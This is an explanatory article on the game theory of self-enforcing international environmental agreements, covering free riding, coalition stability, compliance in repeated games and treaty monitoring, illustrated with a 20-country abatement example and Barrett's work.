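# Self-enforcing international agreements: when countries join, when they comply, and how treaties can change their incentives

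## What must a treaty achieve when nobody can enforce it?

A self-enforcing international agreement is a treaty that every party prefers to join and keep, even though no outside authority can force it to. The idea is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists have developed it mostly for environmental problems such as climate change, ozone depletion and overfishing in shared waters, where many countries would gain from joint action but each has a reason to leave the work to others. They study which treaties can last under those conditions and how much they can achieve.

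Treaties need to be self-enforcing because states are sovereign and no government stands above them. Within a country, the government can overcome free riding by taxing and regulating, as an explainer from the International Monetary Fund describes. The economist Scott Barrett observes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that participation in a treaty is therefore voluntary in two senses. A state need not negotiate, sign or ratify (formally accept the obligations), and a state that has ratified may still fail to do what it promised, because there is often no effective way to force it. International law obliges parties to perform their treaties, but its main remedy for a serious breach is to let the other parties suspend or end the treaty, which is awkward when the treaty protects something they all share.

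States can also leave lawfully. The Paris Agreement, the climate accord of 2015, lets a party withdraw by written notice three years after the agreement enters into force for that party, and the withdrawal normally takes effect a year after the notice. The United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 and left on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025). In 2026 it also gave notice that it would leave the parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, which has a similar withdrawal clause. That exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). The United States had already left Paris once before. A tracker kept by Harvard EELP, the university's environmental and energy law programme, lists approval in 2016,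 withdrawal under the first Trump administration and a return in February 2021. The country was officially absent from the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, but visiting American lawmakers and governors promised that it would come back, as Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*. Most of the theory treats a country as a single player with settled preferences, but an election can change those preferences, as the American case shows.

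### Free riding, and two games

Climate treaties supply a global public good. Nobody can exclude a country from a more stable climate, and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others. Economists call these properties non-excludability and non-rivalry. In *Global Public Goods*, Buchholz and Sandler (2021) add two more properties that affect how well such goods are supplied. These are how far the benefits spread and the "aggregator technology", the rule by which separate contributions combine into a total.

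Take two countries that share a polluted sea. Each can spend 3 on a clean-up. Suppose first that contributions simply add up, so that each clean-up brings a benefit of 2 to both countries. Now suppose instead that the clean-up works only if both countries pay, and then brings 4 to each. The payoffs, net of cost, are these:

| What the countries do | Contributions add up | Both contributions needed |
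|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one pays | −1 to the payer, 2 to the other | −3 to the payer, 0 to the other |
| Neither pays | 0 each | 0 each |

When contributions add up, the countries face a prisoners' dilemma because each does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both contributed. If its neighbour contributes, a country gets 2 by holding back and 1 by contributing. If its neighbour does not contribute, it gets 0 by holding back and −1 by contributing. Benefiting from the other's effort without contributing a fair share is called free riding. The only Nash equilibrium is for neither to contribute, meaning that this is the only set of choices from which no country can gain by changing its own choice alone. Promises to contribute do not help much, because each country will still want to break its promise.

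When the clean-up needs both contributions, the countries are in a coordination game, which is a game with two or more equilibria where each player wants to do what enough of the others do. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is an everyday example. If its neighbour pays, a country gets 1 by paying and 0 by holding back, so it wants to keep a promise to pay. But it is also an equilibrium for neither to pay, because a country that pays alone loses 3. The countries would gain as much from full cooperation as in the prisoners' dilemma. The two games differ only in the middle row, which shows what happens to a country that acts differently from its neighbour.

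Barrett criticizes scholars for blurring the distinction between coordination games and prisoners' dilemmas. Some note that many international problems resemble coordination games, which states handle well without an enforcer, and infer that cooperation in general is not very hard. That inference fails for prisoners' dilemmas, among which Barrett includes climate change mitigation.

### Twenty identical countries

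Two countries and a yes-or-no choice are too crude for treaties, where many countries decide how much to do. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, gives the usual model. A country's abatement, q, is the amount by which it cuts its pollution below what it would otherwise emit, and Q is the total abatement of all N countries. Each country's payoff is

payoff = bQ − cq²/2

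where b is the benefit a country gets from each unit of abatement, wherever it takes place, and c sets how steeply the cost of its own abatement rises. The first units are cheap. The cost of one more unit is cq, so it grows with the amount already done.

A country acting alone abates until the cost of the next unit equals the benefit to that country, so cq = b and q = b/c. If all countries maximise their joint payoff, they count the benefit of each unit to all N countries, so cq = bN. Each country then abates bN/c, and the total is bN²/c.

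Suppose there are 20 countries and b = c = 1. If they act independently, each abates 1, so total abatement is 20 and each country's net benefit is 20 − ½ = 19.5. At the joint optimum, each abates 20, so total abatement is 400 and each country's net benefit is 400 − 200 = 200, about ten times as much.

Yet a country that expects the other 19 to abate 20 does not want to do the same.

| The other 19 abate | This country abates | Total abatement | This country's payoff |
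|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 1 | 20 | 19.5 |
| 1 each | 20 | 39 | −161 |
| 20 each | 20 | 400 | 200 |
| 20 each | 1 | 381 | 380.5 |

When the country cuts its abatement from 20 to 1, it gives up 19 units of benefit and saves 199.5 in costs, a net gain of 180.5. Each of the other countries loses 19, for a total of 361, twice what the free rider gains. In the second row, one country leads by example and ends up far worse off than if it had abated only 1. Abating 1 is each country's best choice whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma with 20 players.

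This simple model ignores differences between countries in size, wealth and exposure to damage, and it assumes that each further unit of abatement brings the same benefit, which need not be true. Barrett notes that if the damage from each extra unit of pollution rises with the total, a country will abate less as others abate more, so its best choice depends on what they do. Researchers work with such models anyway because there is little experience to learn from. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, counts essentially two global climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris, which are too few to settle much.

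### Joining and keeping

A self-enforcing agreement must satisfy two constraints. The participation constraint requires that a country gain at least as much inside the treaty as outside it. The compliance constraint requires that a member gain at least as much by keeping its obligations as by breaking them. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes voluntary participation in a stable agreement as the premise of this line of research, and free riding as the reason for the research's grim results.

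Barrett's 2013 paper defines a self-enforcing agreement mostly in terms of participation. Given which countries have joined, members do not want to change the treaty's obligations and outsiders do not want to change their own abatement. Given what the other countries have decided, no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The paper assumes that members comply, because custom obliges states to keep the treaties they have joined.

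Barrett and Harstad disagree about whether that shortcut is safe. Barrett argues in an earlier article that it is, because a cheating member would at most want to behave like a non-member, so a credible punishment that keeps countries in the treaty will also keep them honest. Harstad sees two differences between joining and complying. A country decides whether to join at the start but whether to comply every day, and a member that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. In the running example, if a country openly stays out, the others can scale back before they spend anything, whereas a member that secretly abates 1 collects 380.5 for as long as nobody finds out. So compliance looks harder to achieve than membership when detection is slow, and Barrett's shortcut is more convincing when detection is quick.

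### Three requirements at once

A treaty can easily pass both tests if it requires almost nothing. An agreement that obliged each of the 20 countries to abate 1 would have full membership and perfect compliance but change nothing. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) therefore sets three requirements, all of which a climate treaty must meet: countries have to join, members have to comply, and their obligations have to include deep cuts in emissions.

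Barrett's history of climate agreements is discouraging. In 1988 a conference in Toronto proposed cutting global carbon dioxide emissions 20 per cent by 2005; by 2004 they had risen 32 per cent. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet the target on their own, and none did. Nearly every country joined the Framework Convention and all of them complied, but it did not require them to reduce emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits, but only for industrialised countries and only for 2008 to 2012. The United States stayed out. Barrett argues that China and India joined only because the protocol did not require them to cut anything. Canada joined with an obligation to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 30 percentage points above that target.

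Fixing one of these failures tends to make another worse; Barrett writes that it usually "only displaces the free-rider problem". When the United States declined to ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan made their own ratification conditional on generous credit for carbon that forests and soils absorb. Granting this credit increased participation but reduced the treaty's effect. Negotiators also made compliance easier by lifting restrictions on emissions trading, which let countries buy surplus permits from Russia and other former communist economies. Those permits covered emissions that would not have occurred anyway, so buying them might not reduce emissions at all. Stronger penalties could also reduce a treaty's effect if countries that fear them insist on weaker targets.

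The running example shows how steep the trade-off is. Suppose a treaty requires every country to abate the same amount, and ask what one country would gain by dropping to 1 while the others carry on:

| Required abatement per country | Payoff if all comply | Gain from dropping to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 150 | 40.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 180.5 |

Doubling the requirement from 10 to 20 raises every country's payoff by a third but more than quadruples the temptation to free ride. The last increases before the optimum add the least benefit and are the hardest to enforce.

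All three requirements can be met, and Barrett's example is the World Trade Organization. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and WTO panels ruled against it. The rules then allowed the European Union to retaliate, and it prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to take effect. Neither side considered leaving the organisation, because membership was worth too much. Barrett concedes that the rules did not prevent the American violation, probably because retaliation takes so long to arrive. More importantly, the example does not carry over easily to a public good. Trade takes place between pairs of countries, so the EU could aim its tariffs at the United States alone, whereas nobody can withhold a stable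 climate from one country.

### Three ways to approach the problem

Negotiators can rely on voluntary effort. Governments choose their own contributions, publish them and review one another's progress, hoping that reputation, public opinion or a sense of duty will lead them to do more than self-interest supports. This approach doesn't change the payoffs, so in the running example each country still does best by abating 1 and would abate more only from motives that the formula leaves out.

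A treaty can also punish free riders by attaching a loss to staying out or breaking the rules. To hold all 20 countries at the joint optimum, the loss would have to be at least 180.5, and someone would have to impose it. If the other countries punish a free rider by abating less, they suffer from the extra pollution too, and a country that expects them to relent has little to fear. The Kyoto Protocol provided for penalties, but only on paper.

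Barrett favours changing the payoffs so that countries need only coordinate. Barrett (2016) argues in a set of slides that the international system is "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination", yet negotiators have kept treating climate as a prisoners' dilemma and relying on voluntary contributions. In the earlier example of two countries whose clean-ups add up, a country that cleans up could also close its market to one that does not, without losing anything itself. If the holdout loses 2 from this, free riding yields 0 instead of 2, which is worse than the 1 it would get by cleaning up, so the dilemma becomes a coordination game. If the lost trade is worth only 0.5, free riding still yields 1.5 and the dilemma remains. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise conclude that an agreement tying trade to a public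 good at best creates a coordination game and otherwise leaves the dilemma in place.

A trade restriction is also a punishment, so the line between these last two approaches is not sharp. They differ in whether the countries that impose the loss would want to do so when the time comes. If closing their market hurts them too, they may not carry out the threat. But they may have their own reason to close it, such as stopping trade leakage, the shift of polluting production to countries outside the treaty. Barrett thinks this is mainly why the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, was believable. Even with a believable threat, there is still an equilibrium in which no country contributes, so a treaty of this kind has to bring in enough countries at the start for the others to want to follow.

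## How do we check whether countries will join a treaty and stay in it?

If a treaty has no trade ban or penalty, a country that stays out loses only the extra abatement that the members would have carried out if it had joined. Economists use a two-stage participation game to check whether that loss is enough to make countries join. In the first stage, each country decides whether to become a member. In the second, the members jointly choose the abatement levels that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider chooses the level that is best for itself.

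In the running example, each of 20 countries receives bQ − cq²/2, with b = c = 1. An outsider abates b/c, as it would without a treaty. If k countries join, each unit that a member abates brings b to each of the k members, so members abate until the cost of the next unit, cq, reaches bk. Each member therefore abates bk/c, which is k in the example. Members of a two-country treaty abate 2 each, and members of a treaty among all 20 abate 20 each, which is the joint optimum. A treaty's size therefore determines its depth. Harstad points out that the order in which members and outsiders choose doesn't matter here, because an outsider's best choice is the same whatever the members do.

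### Internal and external stability

Write M(k) for a member's payoff when the treaty has k members, and O(k) for an outsider's. The treaty is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

M(k) ≥ O(k − 1)

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

O(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

A country that leaves a treaty with k members becomes an outsider to a treaty with k − 1 members, who will abate less than before. The first condition therefore compares M(k) with O(k − 1), not O(k). It also assumes that no other country joins or leaves in response. When countries worry that others would follow them out, they can sometimes sustain larger treaties.

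*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* traces both conditions to a 1983 paper by d'Aspremont and colleagues on price-fixing cartels. Cartels resemble treaties in that members hold back their sales to keep the price up, a firm outside can sell as much as it likes at that price, and courts in many countries will not enforce the agreement. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Barrett (1995) argues that this idea of stability fits international law well because the law respects sovereignty.

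Stability requires more than mutual gain. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, lists profitability as a condition separate from stability, meaning that each member must do better than it would without a treaty. A treaty among all 20 countries easily meets this condition, because each country gets 200 instead of 19.5, but it falls far short of internal stability.

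### Why only three countries stay

With b = c = 1, we work out what one member of a treaty of k countries would gain and lose by leaving.

Its own abatement would fall from k to 1, which saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. It would lose k − 1 in benefits from its own abatement. The other k − 1 members would each cut back from k to k − 1, because they would no longer count the leaver's benefit, and that costs the leaver another k − 1. Staying pays if the lost benefits are at least as large as the saving:

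2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2

This rearranges to k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which holds only for k from 1 to 3, so no treaty with four or more members is internally stable.

External stability follows from the same sum. An outsider deciding whether to join a treaty of k faces the choice of a member deciding whether to leave a treaty of k + 1. Putting k + 1 in place of k and reversing the inequality gives k(k − 2) ≥ 0, so outsiders have no reason to join once there are two members. Here is the whole calculation for 20 countries:

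| Members | Each member abates | Total abatement | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Member's gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – | 19.5 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 20 | 21.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 26 | 21.5 | 25.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 24 | 31.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 60 | 109.5 | 31.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 200 | – | 161.5 |

With three members, each gets 21.5, the same as it would get by leaving the other two. With four, each gets 24 but would get 25.5 by leaving. Two and three are therefore both stable sizes, and the third country is indifferent between joining and staying out. Barrett assumes that an indifferent country joins. Harstad keeps both sizes and adds a third equilibrium in which nobody joins, since a country that joined alone would act just as it does now.

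Either way the treaty achieves very little. Three members raise total abatement from 20 to 26, when the joint optimum is 400.

In the last row of the table, a country that leaves the full treaty gains 180.5 by dropping its own abatement to 1, as before, but it now loses 19 because each of the other 19 countries cuts back by one unit. This loss is the only punishment for leaving. The remaining countries could cut back further, but that would hurt them too, so nobody would believe the threat. The punishment grows in proportion to the number of members, while the saving in cost grows with the square of that number. With more than three members, the saving exceeds the punishment, so a country does better by leaving.

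In this model, the number of countries that join a treaty does not depend on how bad the damage from pollution is or how much abatement costs. For any b and c, a country that leaves loses benefits of 2(k − 1) × b²/c and saves ½(k² − 1) × b²/c in abatement costs. The factor b²/c is in both amounts, so it cancels when we compare them. If b doubles, a country loses more by leaving, but it also saves more, because the treaty requires each member to abate more.

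The number of countries, N, doesn't affect how many join either. Three would join whether there were five countries or 190. But the larger N is, the smaller the share of the possible gains in total payoff that a treaty of three captures. The share is 100 per cent when N is three, 45 per cent when N is five, 12 per cent when it is ten, 3 per cent when it is 20 and about 0.1 per cent when it is 100. In the ten-country example in Barrett's FAO report, where b = 10 and c = 0.25, the treaty raises the countries' total payoff from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

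Even this small gain goes mostly to countries that did not join. In the running example, an outsider gets 25.5 and a member gets 21.5, so each country would prefer to be one of the 17 that stay out. There are 1,140 ways to choose three countries out of 20, and nothing in the theory explains why any particular three would volunteer. Barrett acknowledges that it is not obvious how identical countries would ever arrive at the equilibrium.

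Harstad credits Hoel (1992), Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), and Barrett with finding that stable agreements have very few members. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* gives the typical number as two or three, unless countries have some additional incentive to join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that when many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing treaty can do little to improve on what they would achieve without one.

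### Large treaties that gain little

The limit of three depends on the shape of the cost and benefit curves. If the cost of the next unit rose with the square of abatement instead of in proportion to it, only two countries would stay. Barrett's FAO report lists other variants. The stable treaty has two members when the cost function is logarithmic, and no treaty is stable when every unit costs the same. In another variant, a stable treaty can have anywhere from no members to all N, depending on the parameters.

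In that variant, further abatement becomes less valuable as the total rises. Each country's payoff is

b(aQ − Q²/2)/N − cq²/2

where a is the total abatement at which further cuts bring no more benefit. Suppose that this point comes when the world has eliminated all of its pollution. An outsider's best choice now depends on what the members do: if they abate more, the next unit is worth less to the outsider, and it abates less.

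The order in which countries choose how much pollution to cut then matters. If all choose at once, the outsiders' reaction can make a treaty unworkable. With 20 countries and c/b = 1, even a two-country treaty leaves its members worse off than no treaty. If the members choose first (Stackelberg leadership), they can cut somewhat less, knowing that the outsiders will make up part of the difference. This reduces the burden of membership and, in this example, allows a stable treaty of three countries. Even so, the treaty only raises the share of pollution eliminated from 50 per cent, when countries act alone, to 52 per cent, while full cooperation would eliminate 95 per cent.

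If abatement becomes a thousand times cheaper relative to its benefits, so that c/b = 0.001, all 20 countries stay in the treaty. But they would eliminate 99.9 per cent of the pollution even if each acted alone, and full cooperation adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Barrett found that, in general, when many countries share a problem, most of them will sign only if the gap between acting alone and full cooperation is very small. Low costs weaken the temptation to free ride, but they also lead countries to do nearly all of the abatement without a treaty.

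Some of the large treaties in Barrett's model are stable only because the model allows countries to abate more than they emit. When c/b = 0.001, for example, the 20 countries stay together because if one left, the other 19 would move first and cut back their own abatement, leaving it to abate 12 per cent of the world's pollution. But each of the 20 identical countries emits only 5 per cent of that pollution, so the country that left would need negative emissions.

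Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the leadership model with emissions kept above zero. They found that with more than four countries, exactly one treaty size is stable, and it is two, three or four members. They also found that a member's payoff does not rise steadily as the treaty grows, and is close to its lowest at the stable size. Leadership had seemed to make wide cooperation possible, but in this model it adds at most one country to the original three.

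Rubio and Ulph showed, also in 2006, that large treaties can be stable in the exceptional case where countries cut their emissions to zero. The 20-country treaty with very cheap abatement is stable in this case, because a country that left would still eliminate its own emissions and so gain nothing by leaving. But the treaty still hardly changes anything. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (Sartzetakis, 2022) similarly finds, without assuming particular cost and benefit formulas, that large treaties become stable only when abatement costs fall substantially, and that countries could then get the same benefits by acting independently.

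Leadership also changes how social pressure affects a treaty. In a 2025 model by Sartzetakis, governments care about global norms and their own reputation. These motives lead both members and outsiders to reduce emissions when all countries choose at once, but they enlarge the treaty only if its members lead by choosing first.

Most results suggesting that effective treaties must be small come from a handful of convenient formulas. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, looked for more general conditions. They concluded that the conventional wisdom is not robust, and that under some cost and benefit curves a treaty can be large even when there is much to gain from cooperation. The theory cannot establish whether real abatement costs have the required shape. The specific figure of three members therefore deserves little weight, but the reasoning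 behind it deserves more, because one country's departure provokes only a small response from the others whenever each country is a small part of the problem.

The record is at least consistent with Barrett's pattern. Finus compares broad conventions, in which countries declare an intention to act, with the protocols that later add specific targets. He counts 186 countries that had joined the UN's climate convention, but only 38 that had originally accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol. The convention on air pollution that crosses borders had 48 parties, while the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, whose target was a 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions, had 22. According to Finus, the few studies of the protocols' effects found that countries' cuts under several of them, including Helsinki and Kyoto, were close to what they would have made anyway.

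A treaty's effect is hard to measure because nobody observes what a country would have done without it. Barrett faced this problem in 1995 with the new Biodiversity Convention, which almost every country had signed. Counting members could not show whether the treaty achieved full cooperation or merely wrote down what governments already intended to do, because, as his FAO report notes, near-universal signature fits both views equally well.

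### When countries differ

Real countries are not identical. Barrett saw an advantage in this, because if some countries gain more from joining than others, it is easier to see which of them will join. But differences between countries can also make several stable treaties possible, and they make the members' obligations harder to settle.

The basic model is easy to extend. Let country i receive bᵢ from each unit of abatement, and let cᵢ set how steeply its own costs rise. The members still maximise their joint payoff, and there are no side payments. Repeating the earlier calculation shows that country i stays in the treaty if

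2bᵢ²cᵢS ≥ B²

where B is the sum of the other members' b's, and S is the sum of 1/c over those same members, which measures how cheaply they can abate. With identical countries, the condition reduces to k ≤ 3, as before. A country is more willing to stay if it cares more about the problem, since it then has more to lose when the others cut back. It is also more willing to stay if its own abatement is expensive, because the treaty will then ask it to do less.

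If countries differ only in how much they benefit, the member that benefits least is the first to want to leave, because it has to abate as much as the others while most of the benefits go to them. In the running example, if one of the three members has b = 0.9 instead of 1, it gets about 18.9 inside the treaty and would get 19.3 outside, so it leaves. Even a two-country treaty breaks up if one member's benefit is less than 71 per cent of the other's. If countries differ only in their costs, the country with the cheapest abatement is the first to leave, because it has to abate the most under the treaty. In this case, a treaty can again have at most three members.

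Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, modelled countries that differ in their sensitivity to pollution, with the damage from each extra unit of pollution rising with the total. Stable treaties were no larger than they were with identical countries. With two types of country, any stable treaty was very small, and if the types were different enough, it included countries of only one type. Differences between countries could also break up a treaty that identical countries would have kept.

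Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2012), in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, let countries differ both in how much they gain from their own emissions and in how much they suffer from pollution. They found that large treaties can be stable, even without side payments, but only if the members include countries that gain a lot from their emissions and suffer little from pollution. These countries find abatement expensive and benefit little from it, but they are willing to join because the treaty requires almost no abatement from them.

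A variation on the running example shows how misleading a long list of members can be. Keep ten countries with b = c = 1. Give the other ten b = 0.04 and c = 1,000, so that they care little about pollution and find it very costly to abate. A treaty of two ordinary countries and all ten reluctant ones is now stable. None of the twelve wants to leave, and none of the eight ordinary countries outside wants to join. Compare it with a treaty of just three ordinary countries:

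| | Total abatement |
|---|---|
| No treaty | 10.0 |
| Twelve members, ten of them reluctant | 12.8 |
| Three ordinary members | 16.0 |
| Joint optimum | 104.1 |

The twelve-member treaty covers more than half of the world but achieves less than three similar countries would. Each reluctant member abates 0.0024. The only real effect of its membership is that the two ordinary members take its benefit into account and abate slightly more. This extra abatement removes almost all of their incentive to stay and prevents the treaty from including a third ordinary country.

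Differences between countries help more if treaty members can pay one another, because a country that gains a great deal can compensate one that would otherwise leave. Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations*, simulated how many dead satellites each of 12 spacefaring nations with very different launch rates would remove from orbit. Each nation's share of the benefit matched its share of launches. With payments allowed, a treaty can hold together if its members' combined payoff covers the total of what each would get by leaving alone. Of the 4,096 possible groups of nations, 1,280 were stable. The best of these combined the three largest launchers with the three smallest and achieved 46 per cent of the clean-up that full cooperation would bring. This figure is not a forecast, because they describe their choice of nations as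 somewhat arbitrary and picked the value of a removed satellite for illustration. By comparison, a treaty among 12 identical countries in the basic model would reach about 12 per cent of the optimal abatement.

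## How do we check whether members will keep their promises?

The participation game assumes that once a country joins, it abates whatever the members decided, so the only way to free ride is to stay out openly. In practice, a member can also cheat in secret and, as Harstad points out, benefit from the others' full effort until they notice. To check compliance, we therefore compare what a country gains from cheating before the others react with what it loses afterwards.

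The two tests remain connected, because a country has to comply only with treaties it belongs to. Canada, for example, was far above its Kyoto limit when it withdrew from the protocol in 2011. Barrett argues that if a treaty cannot deter countries from leaving, the question of how to enforce it hardly arises.

### The repeated game

Economists use a repeated game to study compliance. The same countries choose their abatement every period, knowing what the others did before. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a country gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. Suppose the 20 countries of the running example agree to abate 20 each, and that if any country abates less, all of them go back to abating 1 each and never cooperate again. Game theorists call this the "grim" strategy.

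A country that complies gets 200 in every period. A country that cheats does best by abating 1, which brings it 380.5 once and 19.5 in every later period. A constant payoff that starts now and never ends is worth that payoff divided by 1 − δ, so complying is at least as good as cheating if

200/(1 − δ) ≥ 380.5 + 19.5δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to 361δ ≥ 180.5, or δ ≥ 1/2. A country that cheats gains 180.5 immediately and loses 180.5 in each later period, so it complies if the discounted sum of the later losses is at least as large as the immediate gain. Barrett's FAO report gives the same threshold of 1/2 for any number of countries.

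A discount factor of 1/2 corresponds to a discount rate of 100 per cent per period, where a period is the time the other countries need to notice a breach and respond. A government that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year will therefore comply if the others would respond in less than about 14 years. If it discounts at 20 per cent a year, perhaps because an election is near, they must respond in under four years.

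The same threat more easily deters a country from leaving openly. If the others respond at once, a country that leaves gets 19.5 from the start, so it would stay no matter how impatient it was.

Countries that are too impatient to sustain the joint optimum can still keep a smaller promise. If each of the 20 countries promises to abate q, a country that cheats gains (q − 1)²/2 in the first period, and the members comply if their discount factor δ is at least (q − 1)/38.

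| Promised abatement | One-time gain from cheating | Loss in each later period | Lowest δ at which countries comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 8 | 68 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 130.5 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 180.5 | 180.5 | 0.50 |

With δ = 0.3, for example, each country can sustain abatement of 12.4. Each then receives a payoff of 171, which achieves 84 per cent of the possible gain over acting alone. The loss is fairly small because the last units of abatement before the optimum add the least to the payoff.

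Harstad points out that a given promise is easier to keep when there are more members, because a country that cheats then has more cooperation to lose. A promise to abate 10 requires δ of at least 0.5 among ten countries but only 0.24 among 20. This seems to contradict the participation game, in which larger treaties were harder to hold together, but that was partly because each new member raised the obligations of all the others.

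### Imperfect detection and shorter punishments

So far the other countries always discover a breach. Suppose instead that they discover it with probability p, and that an undetected cheat carries on as a member in good standing. The immediate gain is still 180.5, but the country now suffers the later losses only with probability p. It complies if

p × 180.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 180.5

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + p). If countries are not patient enough, better monitoring lets them make larger promises. The last two columns of this table assume δ = 0.6.

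| Probability of detection | Lowest δ for the joint optimum | Largest promise countries keep | Payoff per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 17.3 | 196 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 11.4 | 163 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 6.0 | 101 |

When the chance of detecting a breach falls from certainty to one half, each country loses only 4 of its 200, but the losses become severe when most breaches go undetected.

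The punishment need not last for ever either. If cooperation resumes after T periods, the condition for the joint optimum becomes

p(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) ≥ 1

Each term in the brackets is less than 1, so the punishment has to last longer than 1/p periods. When detection is certain, one period is never enough, two periods are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three are enough if it is at least 0.54. Most of the deterrent effect comes from the first few periods. Asking countries to promise slightly less can also shorten the punishment needed. If the treaty requires 19 units from each country instead of 20, one period is enough when δ = 0.9, and each country's payoff is 199.5.

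Short punishments also limit the damage when governments make mistakes. A false alarm under the grim strategy would lower every country's payoff by 180.5 in every period from then on.

Countries can threaten to return to the no-treaty outcome even when they cannot tell who cheated, because it punishes everyone equally. Harstad describes a version by Dutta and Radner in which countries watch only the total stock of greenhouse gases. They keep emissions low while the stock stays below an agreed limit, and return to acting alone if it exceeds the limit. This saves them from auditing one another, but it also punishes countries that kept their promises.

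Most treaties need some way to check whether individual members comply, and members have to pay for it. *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreements with Costly Monitoring for Compliance* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2009) models a treaty whose members pay an independent monitor to audit them, so that members can sanction any that have not complied. The cost of monitoring makes a treaty worth having in fewer situations. But the treaties that do form may have more members than they would if monitoring were free, and so may protect the environment better.

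The cost of monitoring can make a treaty larger. In a small example, five countries each decide whether to contribute. Contributing costs a country 4 and brings 3 to every country, including itself. Members contribute only if they gain by doing so together. If monitoring is free, two members are enough, since each gets 6 − 4 = 2. Both stay, because if either left, the other would stop contributing. If monitoring costs each member 3, two members would lose by cooperating, so the treaty needs three, who each get 9 − 4 − 3 = 2. All three stay, because the treaty would collapse if any of them left. The total payoff of all five countries, after monitoring costs, rises from 22 to 24. If monitoring cost each member more than 11, no treaty could form.

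### Would the other countries carry out the threat?

According to a group of results called folk theorems, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself, however many players there are. Barrett objects that such a theory cannot explain why countries so often fail to cooperate.

He traces the difficulty to the threat. Suppose one of the 20 countries cheats and triggers the punishment in the grim strategy. Every country then expects 19.5 in each period for ever. All 20, including the 19 that kept their promises, could get 200 by ignoring the breach and cooperating again, and diplomats can meet to propose this. A country that foresees this has little reason to fear the punishment, so it may cheat in the first place.

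No country could gain by abandoning the grim punishment alone, because if the other 19 abate 1, its own best choice is also 1. The threat is therefore individually rational but not collectively rational, since the countries would want to drop it together. A punishment is renegotiation-proof if the countries that must carry it out would not jointly prefer to cancel it when the time comes. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that under the folk theorems countries can begin cooperating only once, at the start of the game. He considers this arbitrary, since countries can also begin again after a breach. In practice, countries often reopen their agreements; the parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, revised theirs several times in its first years.

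### A punishment that countries would not cancel

Barrett's alternative is a rule called "Getting-Even". A country contributes unless it has defected less often than some other country. If one country cheats for one period, the others all stop contributing for the next period while the cheater contributes alone. Everyone has then defected once, and cooperation resumes. If the country cheats for 20 periods, it has to contribute alone for 20. Tit for tat, a better-known rule under which each country copies the other's last move, works less well because one breach can lead the countries to take turns defecting forever.

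Countries in Barrett's model either contribute or do not. In the simplest case, a contribution costs h and brings a benefit g to every country, with h greater than g, so that no country wants to contribute alone. Take g = 3 and h = 4 again:

| Payoff per period | Two countries | Three countries |
|---|---|---|
| Each country, if all contribute | 2 | 5 |
| The cheat, while cheating | 3 | 6 |
| The cheat, while contributing alone | −1 | −1 |
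| Each punisher | 3 | 3 |

With two countries, the punisher gets 3 while the cheat makes amends, but would get only 2 by forgiving it. The punisher therefore carries out the punishment, and a patient country has no reason to cheat. With three countries, each of the two punishers still gets 3, but would get 5 if they resumed cooperation at once. They would rather forgive the cheat, so the threat of punishment is not credible.

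The punishers save the cost of contributing and still benefit from the cheat's contribution, but they lose one another's contributions. That loss grows with the number of countries. In general, a punisher gets g during the punishment and gN − h if everyone cooperates, so the threat is renegotiation-proof only if

N ≤ 1 + h/g

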